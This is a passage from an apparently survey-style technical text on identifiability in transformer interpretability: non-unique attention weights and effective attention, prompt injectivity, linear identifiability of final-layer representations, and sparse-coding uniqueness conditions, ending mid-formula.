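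The new weights must also be valid probabilities. They must sum to one, so the entries of u must sum to zero, which leaves at least n − 65 dimensions. They also cannot be negative. Softmax makes every entry of a positive, so scaling u down far enough leaves no negative entry in a + u. For any input longer than 65 tokens, infinitely many valid patterns therefore give exactly the same output. When almost all the weight is on one token, the pattern can change only a little, and a pattern with all its weight on one token may have no alternative.

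For example, let a head of width 2 have four tokens, with (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) as the rows of T. The attention weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) both give the output (0.5, 0.5), because their difference, (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), gives zero when multiplied by T. The difference also sums to zero, so adding it keeps the total weight at 1. Adding other multiples of it can give the same output with almost all the weight on the first two tokens, or almost none.

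### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of attention weights into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part, which they named effective attention, affects the output. Both patterns in the example have the effective attention (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 0). The fourth token has a zero row in T, so its effective attention is zero however much weight it received.

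They applied this to BERT, an older transformer in which every position can attend to every other. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's middle layers give a lot of attention to the separator token, SEP, which marks the end of a text segment. They proposed that heads attend to it when they have nothing to contribute. On the same Wikipedia samples, the peak at the separator disappeared from the effective attention, as did a peak at punctuation between layers 10 and 12, because most of that weight had been in the null space. The correlation between ordinary and effective attention was exactly 1 for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and fell as inputs grew longer.

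Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on BERT models trained for five language tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention patterns by shape. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to separators, fell from 27.9% of patterns under ordinary attention to 11.5% under effective attention. Blocks, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. On sentiment classification, both shares moved by less than five points. The classifier was trained on 400 hand-labelled examples of ordinary attention, so its labels for effective attention may be less reliable. Brunner and colleagues had examined one passage in which the classification token at the start of the input also lost its weight under effective attention, but in Sun and Marasović's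 larger test that token kept its weight.

Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities. In the example above they sum to 2/3. With the same T, the attention weights (0.9, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04) have the effective attention (0.61, −0.27, 0.33, 0), so the second token's weight changes from 0.02 to −0.27. This happens because effective attention is the list of weights with the smallest sum of squares that produces the same output, and that list depends on how the tokens' value vectors overlap. Choosing the smallest sum of squares is a convention, and effective attention is unique only because of it.

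Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the projection so that the weights sum to one. They also claimed to prove that the weights are never negative, but this is false. If three tokens have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 10 and the attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives the weights 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04.

A simpler option, which Sun and Marasović attribute to Kobayashi and colleagues, is to multiply each attention weight by its value vector and measure the length of the result. This also gives small contributions for the separator and punctuation, but its result for the classification token differs from that of effective attention.

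### What the queries and keys rule out

One reply to Brunner and colleagues is that nobody has to infer attention weights from the output. For a given input, the queries and keys determine the weights exactly, and anyone with access to the network can read them. We can therefore still claim that a query at one position matched the key at another. The proof is a problem for the counterfactual claim, as Naim and Asher state it, that different attention would have produced a different prediction. That claim is false whenever the change in attention lies in the null space.

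Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, further objected that the original proof ignored whether the head could produce the alternative weights. Attention scores are dot products of 64-dimensional queries and keys, so the score matrix, before the softmax, has rank at most 64. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 random alternatives for each. All the alternatives met Brunner's conditions, but every one needed a score matrix with rank above 64.

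Random alternatives are a weak test, though, because those that a head can produce may be rare. Counting free numbers suggests that such alternatives exist. The queries and keys for n tokens contain 128n numbers. Of these, 64 × 64 + 64 correspond to changes that do not affect the attention weights (an invertible matrix and a shift of the keys), and keeping the outputs fixed imposes 64n conditions. That leaves 64(n − 65) free numbers, which is positive for exactly the lengths that Brunner's proof covers. If only one query changes and the keys stay fixed, however, there are 64 numbers and 64 conditions, so there is probably no continuous range of alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude that the attention weights are more identifiable than the first proof suggested but still not unique in general.

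They also built a one-layer model with value vectors of 512 dimensions, which should make the weights unique for inputs of up to 512 tokens. In practice, the weights were unique up to about 380 tokens. At a key size of 64, the model's accuracy on film reviews was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design. These are simple classification tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would affect a language model's performance.

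Even if each head's weights were unique, a layer's total output would not be easy to interpret. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many sets of head outputs have the same sum, so the sum alone doesn't show what each head contributed. An analyst who also knows every head's output matrix can often work this out. In GPT-2 small, these matrices form one 768 × 768 matrix, and if that matrix is invertible, its inverse recovers each head's output.

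An attention layer's output on one text may be compatible with many attention patterns, but the theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues implies that the layer's outputs over all possible inputs determine each head's QK product, and therefore its attention weights for every input. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that much less output is enough. Its proof uses only three-token inputs and one number from the output at the final token, and it merges heads that share a QK product instead of excluding them.

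This depends on being free to choose the inputs. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a task where even the full data don't determine the attention patterns. The target is a sum A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ of vectors from two positions. Two heads can compute it by attending to one position each or by both attending to both positions. For example, one head could use the weights 0.75 and 0.25 with the matrix 1.5A₁ − 0.5A₂, and the other the weights 0.25 and 0.75 with the matrix 1.5A₂ − 0.5A₁. Both solutions fit the data equally well, but training found the one with one position per head every time.

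### Causal masks and long contexts

Unlike BERT, current language models have a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes the resulting attention matrix as lower-triangular, with each row summing to one. Position i has only i weights, so in a head of width 64 the output generally determines the weights at the first 65 positions but not at later ones. Rotary position encoding doesn't change this, because it acts only on queries and keys.

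Today's contexts are far longer than BERT's. With a head width of 128, the last position in a million-token context has 999,999 independent weights, and its output fixes at most 128 of them. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, prove the same result and conclude that preserving every distinction between patterns over a million tokens would take vectors with about a million dimensions. They use this to argue for sparse attention, in which each query uses only a few tokens. When they kept only the highest-scoring 2% of tokens during generation, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within two points of its normal score on tests of retrieval, mathematics and coding. This shows that large parts of an attention pattern can be removed with little effect on a model's performance. It isn't an instance of the null-space argument, because removing those tokens slightly changes the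 heads' outputs.

Many heads in current models put much of their weight on the first token, which, like BERT's separator, usually has little meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects this pattern to the earlier observations about BERT and argues that it limits how much information mixes between positions, which helps with long contexts. A large weight on the first token is therefore poor evidence that a head is using that token's content.

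### Whether a vector still belongs to its word

Labeling an attention grid with words also assumes that each vector still represents the word at its position. After the first layer, attention operates on vectors that already mix several words, so the vector at position 5 may no longer represent word 5. Brunner and colleagues tested this by passing 408 pairs of sentences, 21,723 tokens in all, through BERT. For each layer, they trained a map to predict a token's input embedding from its hidden vector, then found the input embedding in the same text that was nearest to the prediction. A token counted as identified if that embedding was its own. They tested the maps on sentences that were not used in training.

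Without any trained map, hidden vectors stayed close to their own inputs up to layer 4, after which the recovery rate fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine similarity, the rate was still 93% at layer 12. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. The maps transferred better from later layers to earlier ones than the reverse. One trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, whereas one trained on layer 12 identified 94% there and generally more in earlier layers.

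The same vectors also depended heavily on context. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden vector. The median contribution from a vector's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more in 30% of cases. A word can therefore be recoverable from a vector that depends mostly on other words. The lookup is also fairly easy, because it chooses only among the tokens of one text and each input embedding includes the token's position as well as the word.

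### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues later proved, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), that a GPT-style model almost surely maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token. A map that gives every input a different output is called injective.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two final states as a function of the network's weights. Components such as GELU, softmax and LayerNorm are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so the distance is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. To rule out the first case, they construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts first differ before the last position,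 for instance, a head can attend almost entirely to the place where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final state, and because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once. Finally, they show that training preserves the result, because gradient descent cannot compress a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

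In tests on six models, they compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They also recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm that tries vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they give no efficient method for it.

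The theorem applies to prompts, not to arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, since normalisation and attention can map different vectors to the same result. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between two states. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that certain different inputs can have final states that are arbitrarily close, which leads to errors in counting and copying. This is consistent with the theorem, because two distinct states can differ by less than a computer's arithmetic can resolve. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate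 also became harder to separate as contexts grew longer.

### Why recovering the prompt doesn't explain a direction

Suppose a one-dimensional representation assigns 1 to "man", 2 to "queen", 3 to "woman" and 4 to "king". Each number identifies one word, but no threshold separates male from female, or royalty from commoners. We therefore can't infer how states are arranged from the fact that they are all different.

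For the same reason, injectivity doesn't determine a unique set of axes. If we apply an invertible map to every hidden state, different prompts still have different states, but the coordinates and directions change. The theorem also covers networks with random weights, which haven't yet learned anything about gender or royalty. Brunner's recovery rate of 93% is stronger evidence about how the hidden vectors are arranged, because a linear map was enough to recover the words. But if we rotate all the hidden vectors, we can rotate the map to match and recover the same words, so this result doesn't identify a unique direction either.

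Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails to find a property of the input, the information is still present. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it also makes a successful probe less informative. For example, whether a prompt contains an even number of letters is a function of its final state, so a sufficiently flexible probe could compute it even if the model never does.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm and checks the match by intervention. The paper proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complex. Most researchers allow only linear maps. This restriction avoids the result but assumes that the network encodes its features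 linearly, and recovering a prompt cannot test that assumption.

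## Proof from the training objective: what next-token prediction fixes

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state using only dot products and a softmax, so the probabilities constrain how the final states are arranged. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models give the same next-token probabilities for every prompt, then under a mild condition their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. This holds however different the models' earlier layers are, whereas symmetry arguments can only relate networks connected by a known change to the weights.

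### The theorem and its proof

Let f(x) be the final hidden state after prompt x, a vector with d dimensions, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y. The model's probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

For two tokens a and b, the denominator is the same, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

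The left side is the log-odds of a against b, which anyone can compute from the model's outputs. A second model with the same probabilities has the same log-odds. If its hidden states are f′ and its unembeddings g′, then for every prompt and every pair of tokens

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b))

Now choose d pairs of tokens. Put their unembedding differences into the columns of a d × d matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

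f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

L and L′ don't depend on the prompt, so the same matrix A works for all prompts. A similar argument, with prompts in place of tokens, shows that the unembedding differences are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of A. The theorem fixes only differences between unembeddings because adding the same vector v to all of them changes every score by the same amount, f(x)·v, which doesn't affect the softmax's output.

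The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. It holds if some d pairs of tokens have linearly independent unembedding differences in both models, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 required, and Roeder and colleagues note that randomly drawn vectors fail the condition with probability zero. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer always fails it, since the differences between ten vectors span at most nine dimensions.

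### What a linear map preserves

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and two unembedding differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the log-odds are 1 and 2. Let A be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the hidden state by A gives (4, 2), and multiplying the differences by the inverse transpose of A gives (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). The log-odds are still 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × 1 = 2.

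Individual coordinates, lengths and angles have changed. The hidden state's length went from about 2.2 to 4.5, and its first coordinate from 1 to 4. The two unembedding differences were perpendicular and are now 135 degrees apart. A second hidden state, (1, 0), was 63 degrees from the first. It is now (2, 0), which is 27 degrees from (4, 2).

Linear readouts carry over to the second model, because a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same readings there as w gave in the first. Parallel unembedding differences also stay parallel. For example, (1, 0) and (3, 0) become (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and one is still three times as long as the other.

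*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) explains why parallel differences survive by expressing them in terms of probabilities. Under the diversity condition, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are the same multiple of the log-odds of the second for every prompt. But after "Take it", "easy" is far more likely than "easiest", while "lucky" is not far more likely than "luckiest". So in a good language model, such differences can be only roughly parallel.

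The theorem treats f as an arbitrary function, but a transformer normalises its final state, which allows a stronger conclusion. In a model with RMSNorm, we can fold the gains into the unembedding, so that every final state has length √d. If two such models have the same outputs, A must map each of these states to another vector of length √d. With enough different states (in 768 dimensions, 295,296 in general position are enough), A cannot stretch some directions more than others, so it must be a rotation or reflection. The angles between these normalised states are therefore the same in both models, though their coordinates can differ.

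### Models of different widths, or without diversity

Marconato and colleagues give an example without diversity. Three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the differences from the first are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate of the hidden state adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. One can therefore add any function of the prompt to that coordinate without changing the outputs. Adding a cosine wave, for example, turns a straight line of hidden states into a wavy one, and no linear map relates the old states to the new ones. A concept found in the first coordinate of one model might therefore be absent from that coordinate in another model with identical outputs.

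Their main theorem handles such cases by comparing only the parts of the vectors that affect the outputs. Let F be the space that the hidden states span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Projecting G onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting F onto G gives a subspace N of the same dimension. The log-odds depend only on the part of each hidden state in M and the part of each unembedding difference in N, so the next-token probabilities don't constrain the rest of each hidden state. Two models have the same next-token probabilities if and only if invertible linear maps connect these parts and preserve the dot products between them.

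Two models with the same outputs can have different widths, but the dimension of M, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of a model, must be the same in both. In the example with three tokens, the effective complexity is 1, although the hidden states have two dimensions. A model with 1,600 dimensions can exactly match the outputs of one with 768 only if its effective complexity is at most 768.

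### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Suppose a researcher finds that one model represents some property linearly. Marconato and colleagues asked when every other model with the same outputs must do so too. To state this precisely, they consider a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents q linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector b such that, for every text s,

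f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b

This equation only has to hold in a subspace Γ chosen for the possible answers, such as the line along the difference between the unembeddings of "yes" and "no". When it holds there, a linear probe on f(s), the state before the question, can predict the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after the question.

With diversity and equal widths, the proof takes one line. If f′ = A f, then

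f′(s followed by q) = A B A⁻¹ f′(s) + A b

This has the same form as the original equation, with A B A⁻¹ in place of B and A b in place of b, so the second model also represents the question linearly. The same argument applies with the two models swapped, so the property holds in all equivalent models or in none.

Without diversity, the result requires that Γ lie within N and that the directions of f(s) that determine the answer lie within M. An equivalent model can distort anything outside M, so a linear relationship that depends on directions outside M may disappear. For the same reason, parallel differences are guaranteed to stay parallel only within N.

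The theorem defines a property by the model's answers, so if the model wrongly answers "yes" for a Dutch text, the probe gives the same wrong answer. Linearity also doesn't require any meaning, since, as Marconato and colleagues point out, the differences between the unembeddings of random strings could be parallel too. And the theorem implies only that if one model represents a given question linearly, every model with identical outputs does too, not that any model does.

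Researchers often find parallel differences, for instance in plots of the leading principal components of a model's vectors. The theorem would not predict this if diversity failed, because the unconstrained parts of the vectors could be large enough to dominate the plot. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may hold in trained models, or that the architecture or training may favour solutions in which those parts are small.

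### When the outputs are only nearly equal

All of these results assume that two models give identical probabilities. They would if both matched the true distribution of text exactly, but Marconato and colleagues explain why this may be impossible. A model of fixed width cannot represent every distribution, and perhaps no width is enough for real text. A softmax also gives every sequence a probability above zero, while some sequences never occur.

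Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two models with next-token probabilities p and p′, it is the sum over tokens y of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)), averaged over prompts. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero while no linear map relates their hidden states.

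This is possible because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", one model gives "Lyon" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "banana" 10⁻⁶, another swaps these probabilities, and both give the rest to "Paris". The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, but the log-odds of "Lyon" against "banana" are 4.6 in the first model and −4.6 in the second. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses such log-odds to solve for the hidden state, however improbable the tokens are.

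Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that make nearly the same predictions from very different representations. In the first model, all unembeddings have the same length ρ, and each hidden state points mostly towards the unembedding of the correct label. The second model permutes the unembeddings and moves each cluster of hidden states along with its label. Each state keeps its length and its angle to the correct unembedding, but clusters that were neighbours may now be far apart. As ρ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same labels. When ρ rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 for linearly related representations and 0 for uncorrelated ones, never exceeded 0.001.

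These constructed models are nearly certain about every input, whereas text usually allows several continuations. Even so, having several plausible continuations constrains few dimensions of the hidden state. If ten tokens are plausible after a prompt, a small KL divergence tightly constrains only the log-odds among those ten, which fix at most nine dimensions. In a model with 768 dimensions, at least 759 depend on the log-odds of improbable tokens.

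Whether training produces such pairs is a separate question. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one run, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. So equally good models can arrange their classes differently. However, these two models did not have nearly equal outputs, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

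They then defined a distance that, when small, does guarantee similar representations. For each token, it divides each model's log-probabilities by the spread of that token's log-odds against a reference token, then measures how much the difference between the two models varies over prompts. It repeats the calculation with prompts and tokens exchanged and keeps the largest result. Two further terms with a very small weight make it a proper metric. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ counts as much as one with 0.9. In the simulation above, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero.

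If the distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply. The proof also requires the distance to cover every label but one, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight.

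They found some evidence that larger networks come closer to the ideal case. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths on a simple task, classifying points in a plane by their angle, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. With 4 and 6 classes, the wider networks had output distributions closer to one another under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. Roeder and colleagues had also found that linear similarity increased with model size and amount of data.

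Nelson and colleagues describe a related 2024 result by Reizinger and colleagues, that the KL divergence fails to capture differences in other properties of language models as well as in their representations. Two models with almost the same loss may therefore differ in ways that barely affect the loss.

### Earlier layers

The proof for the final layer doesn't apply to earlier layers, whose states reach the output through nonlinear steps. Most interpretability research concerns these earlier layers. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of these layers as an open problem. In 2026, Nelson and colleagues proved a result for them that depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances.

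Let h(x) be the state at an intermediate layer and r the rest of the network, so the output is r(h(x)). Assume that r is bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L, so it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than that factor. (The theorem requires this only locally, for small changes in h.) Suppose a second run with the same outputs has h′ and r′, where r′ satisfies the same assumption. Then r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)), so, roughly, we can get from h′(x) to h(x) by applying r′ and then undoing r. Each step changes distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, so the two together change them by at most a factor of (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². When L is small, the combined map nearly preserves distances and is therefore close to a rigid map, which consists of a rotation or reflection and a shift.

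The theorem states that the intermediate states of the two runs agree up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where c_D and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model. If L is zero, the agreement is exact. The square root makes the bound grow quickly at first. Its value is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. If some change to the intermediate state shrinks to a tenth of its size by the time it reaches the output, then 1 + L is at least 10, and the square root is about 9.9.

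That seriously limits claims about language models. A network that discards some of the information in a middle layer shrinks the corresponding directions almost to zero, so L becomes very large and the theorem guarantees little. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that several popular regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. The theorem also assumes that the runs have identical outputs, so it does not cover runs whose outputs are only nearly equal.

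They tested the formula on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, trained on images of handwritten digits. The decoders had three layers with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a factor α instead of setting them to zero. The decoder's bi-Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1 and 8 for α = 0.5. When the constant was lower, pairs of runs agreed more closely after the best rigid alignment, as the theorem predicts.

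### Choosing axes with independent component analysis

Knowing a representation only up to a linear or rigid map still gives no reason to interpret single coordinates. Nelson and colleagues prove that independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the data are as statistically independent as possible, can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. They apply ICA to each model's hidden states separately after training.

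The first step, whitening, rescales the states so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Any set of whitened states has the identity I as its covariance matrix, so a matrix B that maps one such set to another must satisfy B I Bᵀ = I. Whitening therefore narrows the ambiguity from a general linear map to a rotation or reflection.

The second step picks one rotation, typically by looking for directions in which the data are far from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose two independent coordinates are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data lie at the four corners of a square. Along either axis, the data take the values 1 and −1. Along a diagonal, they take the values √2, 0 and −√2, with 0 twice as likely as each of the others. The variance is 1 in both cases. The average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1, is 1 along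 an axis and 2 along a diagonal, so the axes are further from Gaussian. ICA therefore selects the axes, but their order and signs remain arbitrary. If the data were Gaussian in every direction, no rotation would stand out and the method would fail.

If two runs agree up to a linear map with error ε, then by the theorem their ICA components agree up to a signed permutation with error Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the states and on the measure that ICA optimises. In principle, this gives the guarantee in the third row of the table at the start, that some single coordinate carries gender in every run.

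Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of models pretrained on the same data. They aligned each pair in several ways and measured the average distance remaining between matching states, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. The masked autoencoders in the table are networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their input, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | Reordering after ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
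|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The rigid and linear maps are fitted to matching states from both models, whereas ICA uses only one model at a time. ICA closed 59% of the gap between simple reordering and the best rigid map for the masked autoencoders, but only 25% for the language models, so the language models' ICA axes corresponded only slightly better than their original coordinates.

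The best linear map between the language models removed about 40% of the error that remained after reordering, compared with 82% for the masked autoencoders. This is less impressive than Nelson and colleagues suggest when they call the language models' linear alignment excellent. The best rigid map did nearly as well as the linear one, which fits the argument from normalised final states, but one pair of small language models is weak evidence.

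### Recovering the true concepts

The theorems so far concern statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about how the real factors behind a text produce it. Marconato and colleagues avoid such assumptions and contrast their approach with that of Jiang and colleagues (2024), who explain linear properties by assuming hidden variables behind natural text.

One set of assumptions makes recovery follow directly from the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Suppose each prompt x determines a vector u(x) of true factors, and the log-odds of any two next tokens in real text are linear in those factors:

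log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = u(x)·(v(a) − v(b))

Here v(a) describes how the factors affect the probability of token a. The distribution of real text then has the same mathematical form as a language model's output, with u in place of the hidden state and v in place of the unembedding. If a model of the same width matches this distribution exactly and diversity holds, its hidden states must be f(x) = A u(x) for some invertible matrix A, so the model has recovered the factors up to a linear map.

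This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the log-odds are linear. Suppose the only hidden factor is whether a text is about a man or a woman, and that, given the prompt, it is about a man with probability π. If "he" appears only in texts about men, and as often as "she" appears in texts about women and only there, then the log-odds of "he" against "she" are log(π/(1 − π)). These are also the log-odds of the concept, so the hidden state represents the concept linearly on the log-odds scale.

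Now suppose that each pronoun is used for the other gender 10% of the time. However certain the concept is, the log-odds of the pronouns can't exceed log 9, or about 2.2. When π rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds of the concept rise from 4.6 to 6.9, but those of the pronouns rise only from 2.11 to 2.19. A hidden state that determines the pronouns' log-odds linearly is therefore a nonlinear function of the concept's log-odds, and no linear map can recover the concept's log-odds from it. This approach also cannot recover factors that never affect the next token.

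A linear map also mixes the factors, so recovering each one separately requires further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove that this recovery is possible for autoencoders, though not for next-token predictors. They assume that the true factors are independent and not Gaussian, that the process turning factors into data is smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. ICA on the hidden states then approximately recovers each factor, apart from order and sign. For example, a white square of fixed size moving sideways across a black image is a process that preserves distances, because each small step changes the same number of pixels.

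They tested this on four sets of images with known factors, three of them computer-generated. ICA raised the average score for how far each component encodes only one factor from 0.39 for a plain autoencoder to 0.65. A model designed to separate factors averaged 0.59. On the fourth set, photographs of a real robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44.

The concepts in text are unlikely to be independent. Whitening leaves only uncorrelated components, so ICA cannot separate correlated concepts such as royalty and wealth, just as principal component analysis could not separate cats from cars.

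## Proof from sparse coding: when features can be recovered from activations

If two runs agree only up to a linear map, we need a further assumption to single out particular axes. Independent component analysis assumes that the components are statistically independent, and it finds at most as many components as there are dimensions. Sparse coding, the branch of signal processing that SAEs build on, instead assumes that each activation combines only a few features.

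Suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane and are never active together. Every activation then has one nonzero coordinate, but if we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, every activation has two. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of this. Call a vector k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. For any k smaller than the number of dimensions, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse vector k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the coordinates.

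If sparse descriptions are unique, features could be compared between runs. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary vectors, and let z be the code, which gives the activity of each vector, so that x = Dz. If a second run has the activations Ax for some invertible matrix A, then Ax = (AD)z, so the same code works with the new dictionary AD. If the sparse description is unique, both runs therefore have the same features active on the same inputs, even though the angles between the dictionary vectors may differ. Hillar and Sommer cite an experiment with photographs that fits this. Sparse coding of small image patches normally gives a dictionary of edge-like patterns. After a random matrix had compressed the patches to half their size, the new dictionary looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns.

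The sparse description can fail to be unique in two ways. An activation may have several sparse codes in the same dictionary, or a different dictionary may describe all the activations just as sparsely.

### Several codes for one activation

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied how to find the sparsest code when the dictionary is known. With the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation (2, 1) is 2 times the first vector plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are non-negative and have two active entries, so counting active entries does not distinguish them. A penalty on the sum of the entries favours the code with the third vector, whose sum is 2.41 instead of 3, even if the network built the activation from the first two.

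This example violates the condition that every 2k dictionary vectors be linearly independent. Suppose two different k-sparse codes give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and gives zero when multiplied by D, so some set of 2k or fewer dictionary vectors is linearly dependent. With k = 2, the condition requires any four vectors to be independent, but a plane contains at most two independent vectors. In the example, the first vector plus the second minus √2 times the third is zero, and subtracting the coefficients of this combination from the first code gives the second.

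*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states the condition in terms of the spark, the smallest number of dictionary vectors that are linearly dependent. A code with fewer active entries than half the spark is always the sparsest possible. The spark in the example is 3, so this guarantee covers only codes with one active entry.

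This condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. Random vectors in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769 with probability 1, so every code with up to 384 active entries is unique. But linear independence helps little when activations contain errors. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are independent, yet an error of 0.001 in the activation can move all the activity from one vector to the other.

Coherence, the largest absolute cosine μ between any two dictionary vectors, gives a stricter test. Bruckstein and colleagues show that a code is the sparsest possible if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries. Two efficient methods will then find it, whereas the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But coherence cannot be very low in a large dictionary. With 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, it is at least 0.033, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness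 for more than 15 active entries, and SAEs often use more.

The restricted isometry property, which Candès and colleagues used for known dictionaries, considers whole groups of vectors instead of pairs. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

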